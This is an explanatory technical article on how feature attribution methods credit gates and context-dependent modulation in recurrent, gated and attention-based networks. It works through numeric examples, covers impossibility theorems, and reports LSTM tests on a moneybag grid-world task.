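# Feature attribution and context-dependent responses in recurrent and gated neural networks

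## What does it mean for a unit to have a selectivity, and for context to change it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and outputs one number. Some researchers describe a unit by the kind of input that makes it active. Others calculate how much each part of the input contributed to a single output of the network. Both approaches are simplest when an input has the same effect in every context. In a network with memory, gates or attention, the effect of an input can grow, vanish or change sign depending on the network's current state, much as "bad" lowers the score of a restaurant review and "not bad" raises it.

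A unit is any element whose activity we can measure, such as an artificial neuron, a memory cell, a biological neuron, or a feature extracted from a language model's activity. Context is everything other than the input under study that can affect the unit's response to that input, such as earlier inputs, a task cue, or other parts of the same input.

### Describing a unit and explaining an output

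The selectivity of a unit is the relation between some property of the input and the unit's response. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that the firing rates of many neurons in the visual cortex depended on the edge's position and orientation. A bell-shaped curve describes the dependence on orientation well, and neuroscientists call this kind of curve a tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define it as the expected response at each value of the stimulus property: f(θ) = E[r | θ], where r is the response, θ the property and E an average. For each orientation, f(θ) averages over everything else that varied during the recording, including the rest of the scene, the previous stimulus and the animal's attention.

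*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) describes a class selectivity index modelled on those neuroscientists use and calculated from a unit's mean activity over the test examples of each class. A known limitation is that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), researchers often use some measure of unit selectivity to explain what a network is doing.

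A unit's selectivity is fixed if one description of it holds in every context. Neuroscientists have long known that fixed selectivity is an approximation. Kriegeskorte and Wei cite work in which tuning changes with surrounding stimuli, preceding stimuli, attention and learning. They still consider the tuning curve a useful first-order description, but they warn against treating it as the mechanism and so overlooking influences other than the stimulus.

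Feature attribution instead starts with one input and one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. The scores are called relevance. Every such method needs a reference input x′ to measure the contributions against, and most methods aim to divide up f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the actual input x and the reference.

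A linear model shows both practices. Take f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the input (2, 1), which gives an output of 4. With a reference of (0, 0), the contributions are 6 and −2. With a reference of (1, 1), where the output is 1, they are 3 and 0, which add up to the difference of 3. The coefficients are 3 and −2 in both cases. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the coefficient as the global attribution of a feature in a linear model, and the coefficient times the feature's value as the local one. Anyone who has the coefficients can work out the contributions, so it hardly matters which of the two a researcher reports. When the slope varies from case to case, there is no single coefficient to multiply by, so a description of the model and an explanation of one output become separate pieces of information.

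Attribution and selectivity are easy to confuse, partly because attribution also applies to the inside of a network. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term component attribution for scores given to parts of the model, such as a neuron, for a given output. A neuron can have a high relevance for one output and a flat tuning curve over the whole dataset without contradiction.

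### Recurrence

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The new state is h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h_{t−1} is the previous state, x_t is the current input, and the function F is the same at every step. Everything the network retains about earlier inputs is in h_{t−1}, so they can affect how it processes x_t only through that state.

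*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) uses the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂F_i/∂x_j, to measure this influence. Each entry gives the change in one element of the new state for a small change in one element of the input, and applies only at the state where it was computed. If the entries differ between two states, the same small change in input has different effects in those states.

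This happens even in the simplest recurrent unit, h_t = tanh(w x_t + u h_{t−1} + b), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and +1. Although the previous state h_{t−1} enters only as an added term, it affects the slope with respect to the input, w(1 − h_t²), which shrinks toward zero as the state pushes the unit onto the flat part of the curve. The slope never changes sign here, because 1 − h_t² is always positive.

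### Gates

A gate is a number that scales another number, the signal. The standard example is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, whose designers wanted information to survive over long stretches of a sequence. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give the equations for its memory cells. In the common version with tanh they are:

| Part | Equation | Role |
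|---|---|---|
| Cell input | z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t−1} + b_z) | New content |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t−1} + b_i) | Share of the new content that enters |
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t−1} + b_f) | Share of the stored content that stays |
| Cell state | c_t = i_t ⊙ z_t + f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} | Stored content |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t−1} + b_o) | Share of the stored content that leaves |
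| Cell output | y_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | What the rest of the network receives |

The W and U are weight matrices, and the b are constants. ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden state in the general recurrence is the pair c_t and y_t.

Suppose the cell input is 0.5. An input gate of 0.9 lets 0.45 into the cell, and a gate of 0.1 lets in 0.05. Since every gate depends on the previous output y_{t−1}, the input gate can be open for a word in one sentence and nearly closed for the same word in another. The forget gate multiplies the cell's existing contents at each step, so at a constant value of 0.9, about 12 per cent of the original content remains after twenty steps.

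A sigmoid gate is never negative, so changing the gate alone can strengthen or weaken a signal but cannot reverse its sign. A network can reverse the sign by combining cells. For example, if one cell passes g·x, another passes (1 − g)·x, and the output is the first minus the second, the result is (2g − 1)·x. This is close to +x when the gate g is near 1 and close to −x when g is near 0.

Attention, the core layer of the Transformer networks behind most current language models, also multiplies a signal by a gate. For each position in a text, the layer computes a weighted sum of vectors from the available positions, using weights calculated from the contents of the positions involved. The weight is the gate and the vector is the signal. A word's contribution to the sum therefore depends on which other words are in the text, partly because the weights for each position add up to one.

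State space models are a family of recurrent networks with a simpler update, h_t = Āh_{t−1} + B̄x_t, followed by an output C h_t. In the older models of this family Ā, B̄ and C stay constant over the sequence. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the step size Δ, which sets Ā and B̄, and the parameters B and C into functions of the current input. They call this selection, and they prove that in its simplest form it is an ordinary gate:

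g_t = σ(Linear(x_t)), h_t = (1 − g_t)h_{t−1} + g_t x_t.

The state stays almost unchanged when g_t is near 0, and the input almost entirely replaces it when g_t is near 1.

In the LSTM the previous output helps to set the gate, but in this recurrence only the current input does. The same input therefore produces the same gate whatever came before, as Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should a Gate Look?*. They also show that this limits which tasks the recurrence can solve. In their test task, a trigger token appears, a target token follows it, and the network must output the target when the trigger appears again at the end. A recurrence whose state is a single number can solve this task for any vocabulary and any sequence length if the state sets the gate. If only the input sets the gate, no stable recurrence of that size can solve even a version with three tokens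 and sequences of length five.

The theorem is about one isolated number, though. Gu and Dao report that a two-layer Mamba solved a task of this kind perfectly on sequences of a million tokens. Larger models can bring in context in other ways. Mamba, for example, has convolutions around its core that mix neighbouring inputs before the gate.

The input's effect can still depend on the previous state even if the gate does not. The derivative of the simple recurrence above with respect to x_t is g_t + g′(x_t − h_{t−1}), where g′ is the derivative of the gate with respect to the input. Because this expression contains h_{t−1}, the input's effect changes with the previous state wherever g′ is not zero.

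### Shift and modulation

Context can change a response without changing the effect of the input. If r(x, c) = a(x) + b(c), where c now stands for the context, the effect of context is additive, so a new context raises or lowers the whole response curve without changing its shape. Modulation means that the effect of x depends on c, so a new context can make the curve steeper or flatter, or reverse its slope.

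Statisticians call this an interaction. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) gives the standard criterion that two variables interact if the effect on the function of changing one depends on the value of the other. For a smooth function, this means that the mixed second derivative ∂²r/∂x∂c is nonzero for at least some values. Without an interaction, the function is a sum of two parts, one that doesn't depend on x and one that doesn't depend on c.

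When x and c can each take only two values, a difference over four points replaces the derivative, and *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the formula:

[r(x₁, c₁) − r(x₁, c₂) − r(x₂, c₁) + r(x₂, c₂)] / [(x₁ − x₂)(c₁ − c₂)].

Inputs can interact even if the function contains no explicit product. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) uses sin(x₁ + x₂) as an example, and a plain tanh unit is another. In state-dependent modulation, the network's current state or context changes the unit's selectivity.

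Neuroscientists also distinguish shift from modulation, and have measured the difference. *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors in mouse somatosensory cortex enhances information processing* plotted each neuron's responses with one type of acetylcholine receptor activated against its responses without that activation, over a range of stimulus strengths, and fitted a line. The intercept measures an additive change and the slope a multiplicative one. The slope exceeded 1 in 91 per cent of the neurons, with a mean of about 2, and the intercepts showed no systematic change.

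However, *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* describes two studies of auditory cortex in which switching either of two classes of inhibitory neuron on or off produced both kinds of change.

The two fields' terms do not quite match. Phillips and Silverstein (2013), in *The coherent organization of mental life depends on mechanisms for context-sensitive gain-control*, report that computational neuroscience usually defines gain modulation as a change in the amplitude of a neuron's response that leaves its selectivity unchanged. On that definition, a neuron that doubles all its responses has kept its tuning. The mixed-derivative criterion is broader. It counts the doubling, but it also counts a change of preferred stimulus or a reversal of sign, which the definition of gain modulation excludes.

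Whether context changes a unit's selectivity also depends on which quantity is treated as the response. Suppose a classifier computes a raw score x + c, where x is the input and c is the context, and then converts the score into a probability with a sigmoid. The input and context do not interact in the raw score, but they do in the probability, where raising x from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points when c is 0 and about one point when c is 4. Sarpong and Commey define attribution on the raw score, while Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, explains the predicted probability. Anyone who claims that context modulates an input therefore needs to specify the quantity in which it does so.

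### An average that fits no case

Suppose a unit's response is y = c·x, where the context c is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of x. The slope of y in x is always +1 or −1, but the average slope is ½·(+1) + ½·(−1) = 0. The tuning curve is also flat, since E[y | x] = x·E[c] = 0 for every x. A flat curve is usually read as no tuning to x. The four-point difference, with x and c each set to +1 and −1, is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, which shows that x and c interact.

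Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues ran almost this experiment in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). They simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome had a slope of −5 in the variable X₂ when X₃ was negative and +5 otherwise, plus some noise and a small effect of another variable. They then fitted a boosted decision tree model to the data. The partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average prediction at each value of X₂, was roughly flat, as if X₂ had no meaningful relation to the outcome. When they plotted a separate curve for each observation, holding the other variables at their observed values, the curves split into a rising group and a falling one.

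Their data were artificial, but a similar pattern appeared in a well-known set of Boston house prices. On average, predicted price barely changed with the age of a neighbourhood's buildings. However, it tended to rise with age where houses had many rooms and to fall where they had few.

The slopes cancel exactly only when the contexts are evenly split, but an uneven split can also give an average that matches no actual case. If c is +1 three-quarters of the time, the average slope is 0.5, although the slope is always either +1 or −1. This average would change if the contexts came up in other proportions, even if the unit stayed the same. Friedman makes the general point that when variables interact, an averaged dependence mixes the properties of the function with those of the data. Two laboratories could therefore describe the same unit differently because they tested it on different inputs.

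### Three ways to miss modulation

Saying that an analysis misses modulation can mean three things. We can tell them apart using the sign-flip example with x = 1 and c = −1, where the output is −1 and the reference is zero.

An analysis may give the modulating input c no credit, assigning −1 to x and 0 to c, even though the output would have been +1 with the other value of c. One published rule for LSTMs divides credit between signal and gate this way by design.

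An analysis may also assign credit to c without showing that c changes the effect of x. At c = −1 and x = +1, the product y = cx is −1, and splitting this output equally gives each input a score of −0.5. The additive function y = (c − x)/2 yields the same two scores at this point, so the scores cannot distinguish the two functions. When c switches to +1, the product rises to +1 and its slope in x reverses, while the additive function rises to 0 and keeps its slope.

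Oh found evidence that this matters on real data. For each feature in a prediction, Oh compared its effect in its actual context with its average effect when the other features come from randomly drawn background cases. Oh then used the comparison to give the feature a label such as "amplified", "gated" or "reversed". Across eight tabular datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, received different labels. That range depends on Oh's labelling scheme and thresholds, and none of the data involved memory, so we can infer little from it about how common the problem is in recurrent networks.

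The labels also depend on the mix of contexts in the background data. If x averages zero and the contexts are evenly split, Oh's rules label x "amplified" in the sign-flip example, because x has no average effect to reverse. If c = +1 three-quarters of the time instead, the label in the case above becomes "reversed".

Finally, researchers may label a unit with an average that holds in no context, such as "does not respond to x" or "responds to x with slope 0.5". The average can be correct, but using it to describe or predict the unit's behaviour in a particular context is a mistake.

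This last problem mainly affects descriptions of units, but it can also affect attribution when someone averages relevance scores over many outputs to get an overall importance. In the sign-flip example, the score of x is proportional to c·x, which averages to zero. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but discards the sign, which is what the context changed.

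## How much credit do attribution methods give to a gate?

The gates of an LSTM and the attention weights of a Transformer both multiply a signal, so any method that scores the inputs of these networks must handle products. Suppose y = g·s, where the gate g is 0.9 and the signal s is 2, so y = 1.8. Common methods give the gate scores ranging from 0 to 2 for this output.

The example applies more generally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that if a gradient-based attribution method meets certain continuity conditions, its scores for monomials (products of powers of the inputs) determine its scores for every analytic function. A standard LSTM is analytic because it is built from sigmoids and tanh by addition, multiplication and composition. So if two of these methods give different scores for an LSTM, it is because they score products differently.

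### Dividing one product

The gradient method scores each factor by the slope of y with respect to it, which equals the value of the other factor. The gate therefore scores s, or 2, whether it is wide open or almost shut, and the signal scores g, or 0.9. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses the square of the gradient, which gives 4 for the gate and 0.81 for the signal and discards the sign.

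Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the factor's value, so both factors get 1.8. Occlusion replaces one factor with zero and measures how far the output falls, which is also 1.8 for each. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing a factor, because the output is zero if either factor is zero. But they add up to 3.6, twice the output, so we can't read them as shares of it. For a product of k factors, they add up to k times the output.

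Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

If the reference is zero for both factors, the slope with respect to the gate grows steadily from 0 to 2 along this line. Its average is 1, so the gate's credit is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The slope with respect to the signal averages 0.45, so the signal's credit is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9.

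SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. If the gate switches first, the output stays at 0, and switching the signal then adds 1.8. In the other order, the gate adds 1.8, so each has a Shapley value of 0.9.

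Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the network's output and works backward one layer at a time. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, and the total stays the same (apart from what constants in the network absorb). For a weighted sum, the usual rule gives each input a share in proportion to its own term, the input times its weight. A product has no separate terms, so researchers had to invent new rules for it, and Arras and colleagues compare four of them. Here they are alongside the other methods, all from a reference of zero where the method uses one:

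| Method | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0.9 | not a share |
| Gradient times input | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Occlusion | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| LRP, signal-take-all: nothing to the gate | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| LRP, proportional: gate's share is g/(g + s) | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| LRP, absolute: gate's share is \|g\|/(\|g\| + \|s\|) | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
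| LRP, half and half | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The proportional and absolute rules agree only because the gate and the signal are both positive. If the signal is −2 instead, the output is −1.8. The proportional rule then gives the gate +1.47 and the signal −3.27, while the absolute rule gives them −0.56 and −1.24. At a signal of −0.9, the proportional rule divides by zero, which is why Arras and colleagues add a small stabilizing term to the denominator. The absolute rule avoids this problem.

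A deeper problem with both rules is that they compare g and s by adding them, while the network multiplies them. If we make the signal ten times larger and divide the weights applied to the product by ten, the network computes the same function, but the gate's share drops from 31 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The half-and-half rule matches integrated gradients for a single gate, but not for a chain of gates. Content that stays in an LSTM cell for twenty steps passes an input gate, twenty forget gates and an output gate. If we treat the content and the gates as separate inputs and ignore the tanh on the cell state, the output is a product of 23 factors. With a zero reference, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each factor an equal share, so the content gets about 4 per cent. The half-and-half rule gives half the relevance to the output gate and halves the remainder at each earlier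 gate, so the content gets about one part in four million.

Some methods have no rule for products. Arras and colleagues report that DeepLIFT, which also propagates contributions backward, was not intended for multiplicative connections. Other researchers have since applied it to recurrent networks by borrowing the signal-take-all rule.

### What the reference decides

The equal split under integrated gradients comes from the zero reference. With a reference gate g′ and a reference signal s′, working through the integral gives

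gate: (g − g′)(s + s′)/2, signal: (s − s′)(g + g′)/2.

Shapley values for a two-factor product come out the same. These are the scores for the actual values g = 0.9 and s = 2 with five different references:

| Reference gate | Reference signal | Difference to explain | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
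| 0.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

In the last row, the signal is the same in the reference as in the actual input, so the gate gets credit for the whole difference of 1.6. The first four references all produce an output of zero, yet the gate's score ranges from zero to the full difference in output. These scores are all correct answers to different questions, such as "why is there output here rather than none, given this gate?" and "why is there output here rather than none, given this signal?"

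Researchers who explain a real LSTM rarely choose the reference gate directly. They usually choose a reference for the input words, such as vectors of zeros, and the network computes the corresponding gate value. A sigmoid gate that receives zero is half open, as in the second row of the table. If the gate also has a nonzero constant term (its bias), the reference gate will be more open or more closed than that, and the split of credit will change again. The gate's credit therefore depends partly on a bias that the network learned for other reasons.

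### A gate that is fully open

So far we have treated g as an input that we can change freely. In a network, a sigmoid computes g from a number a, the pre-activation, so attribution has to pass through the sigmoid to reach the words that opened the gate.

Let a be 4. The gate is then g = σ(4) = 0.982, and with a signal of 2 the output is 1.96. The sigmoid is almost flat here, with a slope of 0.018, so the slope of the output with respect to a is only 0.035. Gradient times input therefore scores a at 0.14, but closing the gate would remove the entire output. The gradient with respect to g is still 2, so the credit is lost when the gradient passes back through the sigmoid to whatever opened the gate.

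The gradient through a forget gate is often small in an LSTM that is working as intended. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues note that an LSTM can give equal credit to early and late inputs only if the forget gate is at or close to one. A sigmoid gate is nearly flat there, so the better the cell preserves its content, the less gradient reaches the inputs that keep the gate open.

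Methods that make larger changes to the input recover more of the gate's effect, but the amount again depends on the reference. Setting a to 0 closes the gate only halfway and lowers the output by 0.96. From a reference of zero for both a and s, integrated gradients assigns 0.30 to a, and Shapley values assign it 0.48. The two methods no longer agree because the output is not a plain product of a and s. From a reference where a is −4 and the signal is already 2, both assign 1.93 to a, nearly all of the output. Integrating over a path, often presented as the cure for saturation, recovers some of the gate's effect here, but it recovers most of it only when the path begins with the gate closed.

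### The case for giving the gate nothing

The signal-take-all rule looks odd next to the others, since the output clearly depends on the gate. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues give two arguments for it. The first is that the LSTM's designers introduced gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. On this view, if we want to know which words supplied the content behind a prediction, we should treat a gate as controlling that content rather than supplying it.

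The other argument uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes there. Arras and colleagues model the relevance that arrives at the product as

R(z_g, z_s) = σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · c,

where z_g and z_s are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal, and c is a constant. They then look for a root, meaning a point where R is zero, and expand around the one nearest to the actual values. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so R can vanish only if the signal does. The nearest root therefore keeps z_g as it is and sets z_s to 0. The gate's first-order term at that point is

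σ′(z_g) · tanh(0) · c · (z_g − z_g) = 0.

The signal's first-order term is σ(z_g) · z_s · c. This exactly equals the relevance to be divided if the signal passes through no activation function or through a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). If the signal passes through a tanh, the term is only an approximation, and is about 31 per cent too large when z_s is 1.

The algebra is sound, but the result depends on where the expansion starts. The nearest root matches the reference table's row with a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 0, where integrated gradients also assigns all the credit to the signal. The argument also relies on the sigmoid never reaching zero, which seems a weak basis for the conclusion when a gate of 0.018 is effectively shut. Arras and colleagues themselves say that a different rule would suit a cell in which both the gate and the signal are sigmoids.

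Suppose a cell held 1 at the previous step, the forget gate is 0.5, and the current step adds 0.5, so the cell now holds 1. The rule gives 0.5 to the old content and 0.5 to the new. The forget gate gets nothing, although the cell would hold 1.5 if that gate were fully open. Over many steps, the product of all the forget gates scales down the old content's score. The gates affect the size of the scores, but the rule passes no relevance back through them to the words that set them.

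Giving the gate no relevance is acceptable if we want to know where the content came from, but not if we want to know what made that content affect the output. If a word such as "not" acted on a later word entirely through a gate, the rule would give "not" no relevance by construction. In a game where coins earned a reward only after the agent had picked up a moneybag, Arras and colleagues found that the rule gave the moneybag no relevance.

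A researcher can also apply the rule without meaning to. Software for training neural networks usually lets the user detach a number, which keeps its value but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient times input with a detached gate is the same as signal-take-all. If we write the product as ŷ = [g]·s, where the brackets mark the detached gate, the output is still 1.8, but the gradient is 0.9 with respect to s and 0 with respect to g. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 1.8 for the signal and 0 for the gate.

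They obtain the half-and-half rule in a similar way, by detaching half of the product instead of the gate:

ŷ = 0.5·g·s + [0.5·g·s].

The output doesn't change, but both gradients are halved, so gradient times input gives 0.9 to each factor. Detaching a gate, even for technical convenience, gives the gate no credit. Treating attention weights as constants, a common step in explaining language models, likewise gives those weights no credit.

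### What one score per input leaves out

Even a rule that credits the gate doesn't show that it acted as a gate, because an additive function and a product can have identical scores at a given input, as in the earlier sign-flip example. In the Shapley calculation, the gate added 0 when the signal was absent and 1.8 when it was present. The difference is the interaction, which is lost when the two numbers are averaged to 0.9.

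*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives an example where the scores leave out even more. The paper describes a network trained on XOR, a function of two on/off inputs that gives a high output when exactly one of them is on. With a zero reference, integrated gradients produced the same scores when both inputs were off as when both were on, although the inputs had no effect in the first case and cancelled each other's effects in the second.

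An interaction index also scores each pair of inputs, and sometimes larger groups. Most are based on the four-point difference introduced earlier, without dividing by the changes in the inputs. For our product with a zero reference, the undivided difference is 1.8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.8.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend this to account for the whole output. When their index covers single inputs and pairs, a single input's score is the change it makes when all other inputs are at their reference values. A pair's score is its four-point difference, averaged over the orders in which the other inputs can be added. For the product, the gate and the signal each get 0 and the pair gets 1.8. The index distinguishes the product from the additive function g + 0.45s, which has the same output and Shapley values at this point, because it gives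 each input of the additive function 0.9 and the pair 0.

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues propose, applies integrated gradients twice. With a zero reference, the first round gives the gate a score of gs/2, or 0.9 here. Because this score is also a product of the gate and the signal, the second round splits it equally, with 0.45 for the gate alone and 0.45 for the signal's influence on the gate's score. The signal's score splits the same way. The two influence terms add up to 0.9 for the pair, and each factor gets 0.45 for its separate effect.

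These separate effects are hard to interpret, since neither factor can produce any output without the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that if a function is a pure interaction between two inputs, an index should give all the credit to the pair. Shapley-Taylor does this for the product, but integrated Hessians does not. Researchers disagree, however, on what an index should do in general. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes an older Shapley interaction index whose scores for single inputs are their ordinary Shapley values. For the product, this index gives 0.9 to each factor and 1.8 to the pair, so the scores add up to twice the output. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, no method satisfies all the conditions that researchers have proposed.

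Interaction scores can clarify cases where ordinary scores are confusing. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained Transformer rated it positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" itself had a negative score. A convolutional network trained from scratch rated the sentence negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

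Interaction indices also depend on the reference. The four-point difference for our product is (g − g′)(s − s′), which is nonzero only if both inputs differ from their reference values. If the reference gate is 0.1 and the reference signal is 2, the same as the actual signal, the index is zero even though the function consists entirely of the interaction between gate and signal.

Interaction scores also have no direction. Integrated Hessians and the four-point difference both give the same value if the gate and the signal are swapped. We know which factor is the gate in an LSTM because we know the architecture. We could conclude from interaction scores alone that two words act together, but not that one controls the other.

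If a signal passes through an input gate and an output gate, the output is a product of three factors. A Shapley-Taylor index limited to pairs has no term for a three-way effect, so it gives a third of the output to each of the three pairs, including the pair made up of the two gates. Allowing groups of three would fix this, but the explanation would be longer and take more computation.

Computation time is a serious obstacle even for pairs, since a 500-word passage has 124,750 pairs of words. Exact Shapley-Taylor scores require evaluating the model on every subset of the inputs, so the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the work by first selecting the inputs with high ordinary attribution scores and then looking for interactions only among those. This shortcut is risky for gates, because an input that acts only through a saturated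 gate may have a low score and be excluded.

Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 examples with up to 500 features each. They estimated that an approximate version of the older Shapley interaction index, using 200 random samples, would take about 1,000 hours at the largest size. Integrated Hessians was slower than its competitors when there were few features but scaled better as the number grew. However, it needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network built from ReLUs. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores solves this without retraining, but the scores then describe a slightly different network.

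### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a broader negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It concerns whether a person who sees only the attribution scores can work out how the model responds to a small change in one feature, such as whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the reference inputs. Here, a method is linear if it scores features separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

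Two assumptions are also necessary. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and some of the reference values must lie outside the small neighbourhood in question. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in either of the two ways under consideration near the input and follow any continuous function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent piecewise linear functions exactly.

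Under these conditions, no test based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than random guessing. If we add the test's worst-case probability of correctly accepting one behaviour to its worst-case probability of correctly detecting the other, the sum is at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves. The proof shows that for any score and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both.

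Two functions of a single feature, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², show why. Both equal 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But the slope at the input is +1 for f and −1 for g. The score depends only on the difference between the function's values at the two endpoints, not on how the function behaves between them.

Neither of these functions involves any interaction, so the theorem is not specifically about gates, and it doesn't show that attribution misses modulation in any particular network. It also doesn't strictly apply to a standard LSTM, which computes smooth functions and can't reproduce sharp corners exactly, although the pair of functions above shows that the same problem can arise with smooth functions. The theorem does rule out a common way of reading the scores. Without further knowledge of the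 model, one can't infer from a positive score that opening a gate further would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the gate has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

Several methods from the start of this section fall outside the theorem, but that doesn't guarantee they are reliable. Gradient times input and occlusion fall outside it because they are not complete, since their scores for our product add up to 3.6. LRP falls outside it because its scores depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Under signal-take-all, for instance, the scores for g·s swap if we relabel the signal as the gate.

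The theorem concerns the worst case, which might never arise in a trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and assume that the reference values of xⁿ average between ½ and 1. At x = 1, the score from any complete and linear method then has the opposite sign to the actual slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

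They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores could predict either the direction of a feature's effect or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference of zero than with a reference of each feature's minimum value, but both were often near chance. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. None of the networks was recurrent, so these results support the general warning but don't show how often it applies to LSTMs.

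The positive results are narrower but useful. Within a small enough neighbourhood of the input, the plain gradient can perfectly determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature. This is consistent with the saturated gate example, where the gradient correctly showed that small changes to a had little effect but didn't show what would happen if the gate closed.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly at different inputs. If the model's steepness has a known limit, enough evaluations will detect an effect of a given size with any desired probability. In one example, with ten features whose values may change by 5 per cent, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1 per cent change in the output more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that can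 change together.

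## Do attribution methods find the gating input when the right answer is known?

Researchers have tested how attribution methods treat gates in trained recurrent networks by building tasks whose correct explanation they know in advance. Most of these tests date from 2018 and 2019 and used small networks, so they are better evidence about the methods than about current models.

### The moneybag

For *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues built a one-dimensional grid world in which an agent moves left or right and collects a moneybag and coins. The moneybag is the gating input. It earns no reward itself, but coins earn a reward only if the agent collects them after it. The agent receives the whole reward at the end of the episode. An LSTM learned to predict that reward from four on/off features at each step: one each for the moneybag, a coin, a left move and a right move.

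The LSTM had a modified memory cell:

z_t = a_g σ(W_z x_t + b_z), i_t = σ(U_i y_{t−1} + b_i), c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ z_t, y_t = a_h tanh(c_t),

where a_g and a_h are constants. This cell has no forget gate and no output gate. The cell input z_t depends only on the current input, and the input gate i_t depends only on what the network remembers. An earlier event can therefore change how much a later one adds to the memory only through the input gate. Arras and colleagues report that the trained network worked this way. It stored the moneybag in memory, and this memory opened the input gate of a coin counter.

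The signal-take-all rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional and half-and-half rules, which let relevance pass through the input gate, also gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. When the agent collected coins without the moneybag, the coins got no relevance. A researcher comparing the two kinds of episode could therefore see from the signal-take-all scores that a coin's value varies, but not that it depends on the moneybag.

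The omission matters because Arras and colleagues wanted to redistribute the final reward to the steps that earned it. If only the coins have relevance, the agent gets no immediate reward for fetching the moneybag first. However, the evidence consists of plots for individual episodes, with no count of how often each rule succeeded. The rules that credited the gate also lost a little relevance, mainly at the input gate of the first time step.

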